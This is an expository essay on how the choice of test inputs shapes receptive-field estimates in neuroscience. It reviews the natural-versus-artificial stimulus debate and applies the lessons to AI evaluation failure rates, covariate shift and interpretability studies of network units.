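Natural stimuli often nearly violate this condition. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) explain in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* that such stimuli can vary several orders of magnitude more along some directions than others. Because the formula divides by the variance, directions in which the stimulus barely varied can add a lot of noise to the estimate. Researchers commonly drop those directions, which leaves part of the receptive field unestimated.

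For a nonlinear cell, write r = β·s + g(s), where g(s) is whatever the weighted sum leaves out. The same steps now give

w = β + C<sub>ss</sub><sup>−1</sup>E<sub>P</sub>[s g(s)]

where E<sub>P</sub> means the average under P. In general nothing cancels the extra term, so the best weights change when the inputs do.

### What small examples show

Suppose a cell's response is the cube of its single input, r = s³. If the experimenter uses inputs of +1 and −1, the responses are +1 and −1, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. With inputs of +3 and −3, the responses are +27 and −27, and the slope is 9.

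Each line fits its own data perfectly and would also fit held-out data of the same kind. But the line with slope 1 predicts a response of 3 to an input of 3, while the cell's actual response is 27. Fitting one line to an equal mix of the two sets gives a slope of 8.2 rather than the midpoint of 5, because the large inputs dominate the squared error.

An experimenter who tried stronger stimuli would soon notice the cubic term, but interactions between features are harder to notice. Suppose two features, a and b, are each either present (1) or absent (0), and the response is r = a + b − 2ab. Presenting either feature alone gives a response of 1. Adding these responses predicts 2 for both features together, but the actual response is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

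Testing two features separately, by adding each to an input that has neither, cannot reveal how they interact. Such tests assume that the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the other. *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses* identifies this as the crucial assumption of the spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF), which treats a neuron's sensitivity to one element of a sound as independent of the rest of the sound. AI testers make the same assumption if they conclude that a model will cope with long documents in Welsh because it copes with long documents and with Welsh.

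There are usually too many combinations to test them all, so an experimenter might present random ones and use regression. For this cell, the result depends on how often b is present. If b is present with probability p, independently of a, the best weight for a is 1 − 2p. That is 0.8 when b is present 10% of the time, zero when it is present half the time, and −0.8 when it is present 90% of the time. Three experimenters could therefore report that a excites the cell, has no effect on it, or suppresses it, and each would be right about the average effect of a in their own stimulus set.

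### A fixed rule that looks like a changing receptive field

In these examples the cell followed the same rule throughout, and only the inputs changed. A real neuron could also adapt, meaning that the cell itself changes in response to the statistics of its recent inputs. In either case, an experimenter gets two different receptive fields from one cell.

In *The Consequences of Response Nonlinearities for Interpretation of Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* (2008), Christianson, Sahani and Linden showed, analytically and in simulations, that a simple fixed nonlinearity can produce a spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF) with weights at frequencies and delays to which the neuron is insensitive. This can happen even when the stimulus contains no correlations for the regression formula to correct.

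As a toy example, let a be the change in loudness at one frequency, which is equally likely to be a fall (−1), no change (0) or a rise (+1). The cell fires one spike for a rise and none otherwise. It ignores a second frequency, b, which happens to sound whenever the loudness of the first changes in either direction. Because b accompanies rises and falls equally, its correlation with a is zero.

The best linear description is nevertheless r = ½a + ½b. It gives ½ + ½ = 1 for a rise, 0 for no change and −½ + ½ = 0 for a fall, which matches the cell's response in every case, even though half the weight is on b, a sound that doesn't affect the cell. If the experimenter switches to sounds in which b varies independently of a, the weight on b drops to zero. The receptive field then seems to have shrunk, although the cell hasn't changed.

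Christianson and colleagues concluded that a change in an STRF can't by itself show that a neuron has adapted. So although the guinea-pig experiment showed that the cells were not linear, it didn't show whether they were adapting to the calls or following one fixed nonlinear rule.

Many models of neurons, including Virgili and Marre's, pass a weighted sum through a nonlinearity. For such a cell, white noise can give a more accurate receptive field than natural stimuli, unless the experimenter uses a fitting method that allows for the nonlinearity. Meyer and colleagues explain that regression still recovers the correct pattern of weights, up to an overall scale, if the stimulus distribution is symmetric in every direction. Gaussian white noise meets that requirement, unlike natural films and sounds. They warn that the bias resulting from natural stimuli may be "profound and misleading".

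Lesica and colleagues demonstrated the bias on a simulated cell with known weights of 0.3 and −0.15 and a simple threshold. They could recover the weights using white noise, but not using a stimulus with an asymmetric distribution of intensities, even though its successive values were uncorrelated.

The error is like measuring which eye drives a cell more strongly by counting the total spikes from each. If the experimenter stimulates the left eye 90 times and the right eye 10 times, and the cell fires two spikes each time, the totals are 180 and 20 even though both eyes drive it equally. Dividing each total by the number of presentations corrects this. The correction for natural stimuli similarly counts stimuli more heavily if they are rare for their overall strength, and it recovered the right weights in the simulation.

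### Catching a neuron in the act of adapting

Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006) tried to separate the two explanations in *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*. They recorded from 40 simple cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing the cats both films of a wooded area and white noise with the same average brightness and contrast. Each sequence lasted about nine minutes.

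To address the fitting bias, they first replaced regression with a search for the weights whose output carried the most information about when the cell fired. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the nonlinearity. In all 40 cells, it brought the natural-film weights closer to the white-noise weights, so part of the apparent stimulus dependence had come from the regression.

A smaller difference remained in every cell. The cells were less sensitive to coarse patterns under whichever stimulus contained more of them, but their preferred orientations didn't shift systematically.

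That still left open the possibility that the cell followed a fixed but more complicated rule, whose best approximation would change with the stimuli. Sharpee and colleagues compare this to a curve, whose best straight-line approximation changes with position along it. So they looked for a change over time. They fitted weights to the second half of a natural film, when any adaptation should have been well advanced, and measured how much information the output of those weights carried about the cell's firing in successive 34-second stretches of the first half.

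The information rose with a time constant of 42 seconds (the time taken to complete about 63% of the change), whereas a cell following a fixed rule should have shown no trend. When the same weights were applied to the responses to white noise, the information fell with a time constant of 22 minutes. Both trends would be expected if the cells were gradually adjusting to whatever was on the screen.

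This is good evidence that adaptation happened, but not of its exact speed. Most individual cells showed no significant trend, and the effect appeared only in the average. Weights fitted to white noise showed no detectable trend. The 22-minute figure is more than twice the length of a single sequence, so it depends on assuming that the change follows an exponential curve.

Edelson, Setayeshgar and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of context more directly in *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation*. They recorded from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, while a synthetic pattern jittered from side to side and its contrast drifted within a range that they changed about every half hour. They then averaged the motion that preceded each spike fired when the contrast was 0.25. This average was smaller when the range of contrasts was wider, even though the motion had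 the same statistics throughout. The cell responded differently to the same contrast because of the other contrasts around it.

Some researchers argue that the nonlinearity inherent in motion detection can produce much of what looks like adaptation in flies. The context dependence that Edelson and colleagues found would be harder to explain this way, because it appeared even when the contrast drifted over 15 seconds, whereas the cell combines motion over roughly 50 milliseconds. When the contrast drifts that slowly, it will often have stayed near 0.25 for seconds, so a fixed rule with a short memory would retain no information about the range of contrasts.

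Adaptation is, in a sense, a fixed rule with a long memory. If "the input" includes everything the animal has seen in the past half hour, the cell may be applying the same rule throughout. In practice, the longer the memory, the more history an experimenter has to control before two presentations count as the same input.

### Failure rates are averages over inputs

AI testers seldom fit receptive fields to their models. They more often report a model's failure rate, which also depends on the inputs. If P(x) is the probability of input x and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on it, the failure rate is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all inputs. P differs between the tester's inputs and the users' inputs. Statisticians call this difference covariate shift when the rule connecting input to output stays the same.

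Consider two imaginary models tested on adversarial inputs, which someone has designed to make a model fail, and on ordinary ones.

| Inputs | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial only | 20% | 10% |
| Ordinary only | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Half adversarial, half ordinary | 10.05% | 5.15% |
| One adversarial input in 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.31% |

On the test where half the inputs are adversarial, model B looks about twice as safe. In a deployment where one input in 1,000 is adversarial, model A fails less than half as often as model B. The ranking switches when adversarial inputs make up about 2% of the total. The test measured both models accurately on both kinds of input, but its mix of inputs did not represent the deployment.

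A developer might still prefer model B, because a failure under attack may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, model B causes less total harm when each adversarial failure is more than about twenty times as bad as an ordinary failure. The developer can make this judgment about harm only by keeping the two failure rates separate, because the combined rate of 5.15% merges them.

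With two kinds of input, the error in the combined failure rate equals the difference between the two failure rates multiplied by the difference between the test's share of adversarial inputs and the real share. For model A, that is 19.9 percentage points times 0.499, or about 9.9 points. The error is zero if the model fails equally often on both kinds of input or if the test uses the real proportions.

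This dependence on inputs doesn't require the model to be nonlinear. A linear neuron has the same weights under every set of sounds, but its average response rises if the experimenter plays more of the sounds that excite it. Likewise, a model's failure rate changes with the mix of inputs whenever it fails more on some inputs than on others. The AI tester's problem is therefore in one respect more basic than the neuroscientist's, and this part of it would exist even if experiments with tones and gratings had described neurons perfectly.

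Nonlinearity matters when a tester wants to predict failures on a kind of input the test left out. The tester then has to estimate the unknown failure rate from the known ones, which is like using the cubic cell's slope at ±1 to estimate its slope at ±3.

### Networks with fixed weights

Artificial networks are nonlinear in the relevant way, and two units are enough to reproduce the interacting cell. A common type of artificial unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Suppose the first unit computes a + b, the second computes a + b − 1, and the network subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's. The result is 1 − 0 = 1 when one feature is present and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are.

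The features a and b can also vary smoothly rather than just being on or off. When their sum is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, and the network behaves like a weighted sum with a weight of +1 on each feature. Above 1, the second unit is also active, and the effective weights become −1. This change happens because different inputs activate different units, while the network itself stays the same.

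*Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* used this property to study individual neurons in human auditory cortex. The researchers trained deep networks to predict how each neuron responds to speech. For most of the neurons, the networks explained more of the variance than a linear STRF did. At any instant, such a network is equivalent to a linear STRF, which the researchers could extract and display. This STRF changed with the speech, sometimes in strength, sometimes in timing and sometimes in shape.

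A language model's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, but its behaviour can shift a good deal within a conversation. After reading a few worked examples, it may copy their format, and after many turns of role-play, it may answer a question differently from how it would have at the start.

The effect of earlier turns on a model's replies resembles adaptation in a neuron, but it is easier to analyse. The model receives the earlier turns as text each time it writes a reply, so the input is the whole conversation, and the rule connecting input to output does not change. The same is true of search results, and of notes that a product saves between conversations, provided they enter as text. Within one version of a model, a difference between test and deployment behaviour is therefore a case of covariate shift, as long as the tester counts everything the model receives as part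 of the input.

A tester can also remove earlier turns by starting a new conversation, whereas Sharpee and colleagues could not remove what their cats had already been shown. The tester can therefore send the same question with and without the earlier turns and compare the answers. But a test made up of single short questions samples only short histories, and the same question asked after forty turns is a different input.

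AI models share this property in general, but the mathematics can't show whether they share it to a degree that matters.

### How large is the error?

Stimulus dependence can be small. If the experimenter had compared inputs of ±1 and ±1.1 on the cubic cell, the slopes would have been 1 and 1.21, close enough that few people would have called the first one misleading. *Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex* reports that real neurons had very similar STRFs for different kinds of synthetic sound, and calls the STRF a robust linear descriptor of the cell. By contrast, the guinea-pig STRFs for ripples and calls had little in common.

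These findings needn't conflict. The synthetic sounds may have resembled one another in the features that affected the cells' responses, whereas calls differ from ripples in more respects. A description that is accurate for several artificial stimuli could still be inaccurate for a natural one.

Knowing how nonlinear a system is isn't enough to determine the size of the error either. Suppose a system's response to an input s is r = s + s². Inputs of +1 and −1 produce responses of 2 and 0, so the slope between them is 1. Inputs of +3 and −3 produce responses of 12 and 6, and the slope is again 1. The squared term raises the average response from 1 to 9 but doesn't change the slope, because it adds the same amount on both sides of zero. A researcher could therefore ignore this nonlinearity when estimating the slope, but not when estimating the average response.

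To predict the error in a particular case, a neuroscientist would need to know g(s), the part of the response that the weights leave out, for both natural and artificial inputs. An AI tester would need the model's failure rate on each kind of input and the share of each kind in deployment. If the test included no long conversations, the tester would have to measure the failure rate on them separately.

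## Whether the stimuli or the fitted models were at fault

In 2005, vision researchers disagreed about why models predicted neurons' responses poorly. Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that experimenters had relied on the wrong stimuli, among other mistakes. Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon replied that artificial stimuli had served the field well and that the fitted models were too simple. Which side is right affects whether AI testers should change their inputs or their analysis.

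### The estimate that 85% of V1 is unexplained

Olshausen and Field estimated that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. They reached this figure by combining the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had adequately sampled with the share of those neurons' responses to natural scenes that models could predict.

In the lecture slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimates how many neurons experimenters had missed. Some 5–10% have spikes too small to detect easily, another 5–10% seem unresponsive, and 50–60% fire too rarely to attract attention. Because these groups overlap somewhat, Olshausen puts the share of adequately sampled neurons at 40%, and calls that generous.

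The estimate that a large share of neurons are quiet comes from the brain's energy budget, which suggests that the average cortical neuron fires no more than about one spike per second. An experimenter who moves a single electrode through the cortex, listening for activity, tends to find the busier cells. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per second, as in one of Olshausen's examples, an experimenter who overlooks every cell below that mean misses 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or 63%, of the population. The remaining cells average two spikes per second.

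Olshausen estimates that models explain 30–40% of the variance in the sampled neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the midpoint of that range, 0.35, by 0.4 gives 0.14, which leaves 86% unexplained.

This calculation treats the responses of every unsampled neuron as entirely unexplained. Of the 86 percentage points, 60 come from neurons that nobody had properly examined and 26 from unpredicted responses in the neurons that experimenters had studied. If the quiet, unsampled neurons turned out to be as predictable as the studied ones, the unexplained share would fall to 65%. The 85% figure therefore depends more on which neurons the electrodes detect than on which stimuli experimenters use.

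Olshausen makes a separate argument about stimuli in the review by Carandini and colleagues. Because V1 cells are nonlinear and nobody can test them with every possible image, experimenters have to assume something about where the important nonlinearities will appear. Olshausen and Field make the sensible but uncertain assumption that they will appear when an animal sees the kinds of scene it meets in life.

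Olshausen's better evidence is how the models fail. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing during a natural film, and its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts. In V1, the models miss some bursts entirely and predict others that never happen. Olshausen doubts that small corrections will fix this, and suspects that the surrounding network influences the responses. He estimates that 60–80% of the variance in the response of a cell in layer 4, the cortex's main input layer, depends on other V1 neurons or on inputs from outside the lateral geniculate nucleus.

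A rich enough model whose only input is the film could still capture the network activity that the film causes, because that activity is a function of the film. Activity unrelated to the film counts as noise.

Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argue more moderately that simple stimuli alone may not be enough, and that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how the early visual system works. An experiment from the same group gives one reason. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes*, measured how sensitive V1 cells were to particular features in natural images and in random stimuli. Complex cells were markedly more sensitive to the same features in natural images, while simple cells were not.

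The cause was the alignment of components in natural images. Any image is a sum of gratings, and an edge appears where the stripes of many gratings line up. Random patterns can contain the same gratings at the same strengths without this alignment. An experimenter who used only random patterns could therefore correctly identify a complex cell's preferred feature but underestimate how strongly the cell responds to it in a real scene.

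### The case for artificial stimuli

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) rejects both the charge of failure and the proposed remedy. It starts from what it calls the old standard model, which dates from around 1985 and gives a simple cell one filter and a complex cell two, followed by a threshold for firing. Later research showed that some cells need more filters, that several mechanisms adjust a cell's sensitivity to brightness, contrast and timing, and that cells adapt to contrast over time. Stimuli in the surround can also suppress a cell, and real spikes are less random than the model assumes.

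Rust and Movshon point out that researchers discovered all these extensions with synthetic stimuli rather than natural ones. This is good evidence that bars and gratings can reveal nonlinear behaviour. It is weaker evidence against using natural stimuli, because few researchers used them for most of the period.

They also claim that nobody had found a V1 response to natural stimuli that a new standard model, with all these extensions, fails to capture. But they acknowledge that nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell, so the claim stood partly because no one could test it. Carandini and colleagues likewise knew of no attempt to build a V1 model with many of the known nonlinear parts and test it on complex films. Until someone did, they wrote, the field would remain open to Olshausen's criticisms.

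Rust and Movshon's explanation for the poor predictions is simpler than Olshausen's. Averaging the images that precede a cell's spikes fits a particular model, usually some variant of the old standard one, even though the method can seem free of theory. Such a model lacks surround suppression and contrast adaptation, which probably both matter a great deal in natural scenes. Its bad predictions are therefore unsurprising and are no evidence of an undiscovered mechanism.

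Correlations within natural images are another problem. An experimenter can correct for them if the cell is simple, but if it's unclear how the cell works, the correction requires assumptions about that. Rust and Movshon find it ironic that researchers would need a full model of the neuron to know which properties of natural scenes matter to it, since the experiment was supposed to produce that model.

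Rust and Movshon finish by supposing that researchers combine every known mechanism in one model, and it still fails on natural scenes. The researchers could infer from the failure that something is missing, but not what. To find out, they would have to design artificial stimuli that test specific hypotheses. Rust and Movshon would therefore build models with artificial stimuli and reserve natural stimuli for testing them.

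### Which claims conflict

Much of what the two sides argue is compatible. Both want models that predict responses to natural scenes, and both think existing models leave out a lot. Rust and Movshon allow that natural stimuli may be the best way to start exploring higher visual areas, where researchers know less about the circuits.

Bad stimuli and bad models are also partly overlapping explanations, because the fitted parameters depend on the stimuli mainly when the model has the wrong form. That is why David and Gallant could improve predictions by changing the model, while an earlier experiment improved them by changing the stimuli used for fitting. Better analysis still can't make up for a kind of input that the experimenter never used.

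Two disagreements remain. One is whether researchers should use natural stimuli to build models of V1, as well as to test them. Carandini and colleagues defend artificial stimuli by citing Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who clamped a nerve cell's voltage, which never happens in nature, to work out how the cell produces a spike. Injecting a natural-looking current would probably not have led them to their equations. But they already knew that they needed to control voltage. It's much less clear which simple stimuli an experimenter should choose for V4, a higher visual area, where one model based on orientation and stripe width explained only about 10% of the explainable variance.

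The other disagreement is over whether the missing parts are mechanisms researchers already know about. Gallant's section of the review describes a result that slightly favours the advocates of natural stimuli. Besides films and random gratings, his group showed monkeys rapid sequences of natural images. These had the spatial structure of the films but the timing of the gratings, which let the researchers separate the effects of timing and spatial structure. Timing had a large effect on the fitted receptive fields, which Gallant calls unanticipated, while spatial structure had a subtler effect, mainly on inhibition. The researchers noticed the effect of timing by using natural films, and the image sequences, which were partly artificial, helped them locate its cause.

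The dispute was still going when the Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016) brought several of these views together. Movshon listed what lines, gratings and random dots had revealed and asked, "What more could a reasonable person want?" Johannes Burge argued that the field was full of models that account very well for performance with artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones. In Burge's work on depth and motion, rules optimised for natural stimuli also predicted how people performed with the classic artificial ones.

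### Recording from cells without hunting for them

Olshausen later followed up his complaint about sampling in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function* (Köster and Olshausen, 2013). He and Köster placed 32-channel probes across all the layers of the visual cortex in anaesthetised cats. They analysed the 103 cells that fired more than once a second on average during a long natural film, rather than searching for cells that responded to a moving bar. They also showed the cats one 30-second clip sixty times.

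Repeated showings of the film clip provided a noise ceiling for single responses, with the average response to the other showings used to predict the response to each one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the linear receptive field models scored only slightly above 0.5 for most cells. Many cells responded to the clip in ways that these models didn't capture. A more flexible model did better than the linear one for 94 of the 103 cells, but it still usually fell well short of the noise ceiling.

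The share of visually responsive cells also varied by layer. By Köster and Olshausen's cutoff, it was 62% in layer 4 and 8% in layer 6, the deepest. An experimenter who looks for strong responses will therefore overlook much of the cortex's deep layers.

These results support the complaint about sampling more than the complaint about stimuli. The models used only a small patch of the film around each receptive field and lacked most of the extra mechanisms on Rust and Movshon's list. Rust and Movshon could therefore give the same reply as before. The minimum firing rate also excluded the very quiet cells that make up most of Olshausen's missing 60%. The cells' responsiveness drifted within minutes, but the film used for fitting and the repeated clip were about an hour apart.

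A much larger survey found a similar pattern in mice. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, fewer than 10% of the 60,000 neurons in the Allen Brain Observatory dataset responded as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably, but in a more specialised way than the model describes. The rest didn't respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. The textbook model was based on studies of cats and monkeys, so the difference in species may explain part of the mismatch.

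### When natural inputs make a model look too good

The best demonstration of Rust and Movshon's worry about correlations came from research on hearing. Speech has a characteristic rhythm, set roughly by its syllables. A model that measures only rhythm can correctly predict that a brain region responds more to speech than to rain, even if the region responds to some other property of speech.

The correction for correlated frequencies that Theunissen and colleagues used on birdsong doesn't help here, because the model leaves out the feature that drives the response. Suppose the response equals a feature v, but the model contains only u, which has a correlation of 0.9 with v across natural sounds. The model will explain 0.9², or 81%, of the variance. It will do about as well on held-out natural sounds, because u and v are correlated in those too. To expose the mistake, an experimenter needs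 sounds in which u and v are less strongly correlated.

Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, made such sounds to test a common model of the auditory cortex. The model's first stage splits sound into frequency bands, much as the cochlea does. Its second stage is a bank of filters that measure how quickly loudness fluctuates over time and how it varies across frequencies.

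The researchers made a matched stimulus for each of 36 natural sounds, including speech and music. They started with noise and adjusted it repeatedly until each filter's output took each value about as often as it did for the natural sound, though not necessarily in the same order. The model therefore gives both sounds the same response, averaged over time. The model determines which properties match, so the two can still sound very different to a listener. For example, a matched version of speech may keep its typical rhythms but lose its recognisable speech sounds.

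Norman-Haignere and McDermott then played both sets to people in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood-related signals in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain many neurons. They scored the difference between a voxel's responses to the two sets from 0 (identical) to about 1 (no correspondence).

The scores were close to 0 in primary auditory cortex after correction for noise, and rose farther away, reaching nearly 1 in some voxels. One primary voxel had an uncorrected score of 0.10, about the same as the 0.09 between two measurements of its responses to the same sounds. A voxel outside primary cortex scored 0.73, although its repeat measurements differed by only 0.08. The increase appeared in both hemispheres of all eight people they scanned most.

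The usual method of fitting a model to the responses to some natural sounds and predicting the responses to others had largely hidden this difference. When Norman-Haignere and McDermott used it, the model did relatively well both inside and outside primary cortex. Outside, much of that success must have come from features that only correlate with whatever drives the response. The model's features were still relevant there, since matched music produced a stronger response in the music-selective component of the data than other matched sounds did, though a weaker one than real music.

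This result supports Rust and Movshon's warning about correlations, but it weakens their plan to use natural stimuli as the benchmark, because the model did fairly well on natural sounds even in regions that it describes badly. It also weakens the case for simple stimuli, because the sounds that revealed the model's failures were not simple. Norman-Haignere and McDermott had to derive them from natural sounds, and a pure tone could not have shown whether rhythm explains a response to speech.

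The mismatch outside primary cortex is stronger evidence than the match inside it, because a large difference between responses to the two sets rules out the model, while a small one is consistent with any model that treats the sets alike. Voxels also average over many neurons, whose individual responses to the two sets may differ more. Norman-Haignere and McDermott suggest that this averaging may partly explain why researchers recording from animals have found such filters inadequate even in primary cortex.

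Real messages to an AI system can have correlated features too. If most users who write long prompts are asking about programming, a low failure rate on long prompts may be due to the topic rather than the length. Collecting more messages with the same pattern won't show which is responsible, but a tester can write long prompts about other topics.

### When natural inputs leave something out

Natural data can also mislead because it contains too few examples of something important. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo, 2019) studied a model of human vision fitted to a large database of photographs with noise, compression errors and other distortions. People had rated how bad each photograph looked.

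One phenomenon that such a model should reproduce is masking: a faint pattern is harder to see on top of a similar pattern. Their model produces masking through divisive normalisation, in which other units reduce a unit's response. Leaving out its sign, the response of unit i is

x<sub>i</sub> = e<sub>i</sub> / (b<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub>H<sub>ij</sub>e<sub>j</sub>)

where e<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the pattern that the unit detects, b<sub>i</sub> is a constant, and H<sub>ij</sub> sets how much unit j suppresses unit i. If e<sub>i</sub> is 4 and b<sub>i</sub> is 1, the response is 2 when the suppressing sum is 1, but only 0.5 when the sum is 7.

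In the first version of the model, these units suppressed only others with the same preferred stripe width and orientation. This version predicted people's ratings better than SSIM, a widely used measure of image similarity. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then tried it on artificial patterns. People find fine stripes harder to see against a background of fine stripes than against a background of coarse ones, but in the model, coarse backgrounds suppressed the response to fine stripes as much as fine backgrounds did.

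They fixed this by letting units with different preferred stripe widths suppress one another and adjusting the strength of the suppression by hand. The repaired version got the masking effects roughly right and predicted the ratings about as well as the original, so the ratings gave no reason to prefer it. The database's photographs included some masking, but no systematic examples of different stripe widths masking one another.

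The model's design was partly to blame, because the first version allowed no suppression between stripe widths at that stage. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues did not fit the more flexible version directly to the database, so their experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have produced the same error. They also judged the masking by its general trend, without fitting the model to measurements of what people could see.

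They advise alternating between fitting a model to natural data and correcting it with artificial stimuli. This differs from Rust and Movshon's plan because here natural data helps to build the model. A talk on the retina listed by World Wide (2025) describes another combination, in which researchers make small changes to natural scenes and measure how each change affects a cell's response. The scene stays mostly natural, and the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

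### The same argument about people and networks

Cognitive scientists are having a similar argument about how to compare people with artificial networks. Some object to very simple tasks because many mechanisms can solve them, including ones that could never work in everyday situations. They want models that can handle many kinds of realistic tasks, and experiments rich enough to distinguish between those models.

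Critics reply that people bring a lifetime of natural experience to even the simplest artificial task. They add that a network can do well on natural images without seeing as people do. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on an object's texture, while people rely mostly on its shape. Texture and shape usually indicate the same object in ordinary photographs, so researchers need unusual images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, to tell which one a network is using.

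Both objections are about rival explanations that fit the same data. Simple tasks can fail to separate these explanations because the inputs vary too little, and natural images can fail because so many features vary together. Realism alone doesn't solve either problem. The experimenter needs inputs, whether natural, artificial or a mixture, for which the explanations predict different responses.

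The critics' point about experience also applies to language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone tests them. A simple, artificial prompt can therefore show how a model uses what it has learned.

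## Artificial inputs and the study of units inside artificial networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Much as Hubel and Wiesel did with cats, they pick one part, present many inputs and look for what the inputs that produce the strongest responses have in common. Some inputs are photographs or ordinary text, and others are images or sentences made for the experiment. The best-known comparisons of natural and artificial inputs date from before 2025 and used networks much smaller than today's, so they are better evidence about the methods than about current models. Work from 2025 and 2026 has reopened several of the questions they addressed.

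### What a researcher can do to a network but not to a brain

A unit in an artificial network is a number that the network computes from its input. Researchers can record every unit at once, so Olshausen's complaint that electrodes miss quiet neurons does not apply. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) passed 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018, and recorded all 768 units in its final layer for each sentence. By comparison, Köster and Olshausen analysed 103 cells.

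A unit in an artificial network normally produces the same value every time it gets the same input, so researchers don't need to repeat inputs or estimate a noise ceiling. Any error in predicting the unit's value comes from their description of the unit. Researchers can also read the network's weights, switch off a part to see how the output changes, or calculate how a small change to the input would affect any unit.

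But researchers still have to choose the inputs and usually have to describe what the effective ones have in common. They can make mistakes at either step, however good the recording is.

### Images made to excite one unit

Feature visualisation creates an image that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. A program starts with random noise, works out for each pixel whether brightening it would raise the unit's activity, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps. It repeats this many times. Each step is

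x<sub>new</sub> = x + η ∂a/∂x

where x is the list of pixel values, a is the unit's activity and η is a small step size. If the unit computes 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, each step brightens the first pixel twice as much as it darkens the second, so the changes show the unit's weights. For a nonlinear unit, the derivatives change along with the image. The final image then shows one input that excites the unit strongly, and gives little idea of how the unit responds to anything else.

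The basic method produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural-looking ones. Part of what a viewer sees therefore comes from the constraints rather than the unit.

The case for optimised images resembles the case for gratings. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always contain dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. An optimised image should contain only the features that affect the unit's response.

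*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether reference images help people predict a unit's behaviour. The study used Inception V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters all over an image. Each unit was a feature map, the output of one filter averaged across the image. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

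The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger when the references were arranged the same way, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Photographs also led to more correct answers for units that researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret.

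Photographs had an advantage because the images participants had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to explain how networks handle natural inputs. A more serious limitation is that the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activity, so the scores are close to a best case and don't show how well people could predict intermediate responses. A participant could also succeed by matching dogs to dogs, without knowing whether the unit responded to the eyes or the face.

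In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that kind of knowledge. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different place. One square reduced the unit's activity as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's activity, they should have helped participants more than photographs did.

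The experiment recruited 323 people online. They scored about 60% with no reference images, and between 66% and 68% with synthetic images, photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The simple rule of choosing the copy whose main object was least covered scored 63%. The two researchers who took the test did only slightly better than the online participants.

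The synthetic images gave people some information, but no more than ordinary photographs did. However, the squares were 90 pixels wide, and one square might cover an eye and much of the face, so the task may have been too coarse to reveal the fine distinctions that researchers wanted synthetic images to show.

### A unit with three apparent meanings

Natural inputs can mislead too, although photographs did well in those experiments. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that most activated each BERT unit they examined. For unit 221, the pattern depended on where the sentences came from. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

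All of these sentences were natural in that people had written them for other people. But each collection covered a narrow range of English, so the most effective sentences in one could have little in common with those in another. A neurophysiologist who shows a cell only films of woodland runs a similar risk.

Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences they examined for individual units in BERT, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are weighted sums of all 768 units with randomly chosen weights. A pattern was therefore poor evidence that a particular unit had a particular job. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will tend to resemble one another.

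Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on annotators. They sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. Only two of the 120 possible orderings of five groups are steady, so this should happen by chance 1.7% of the time. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

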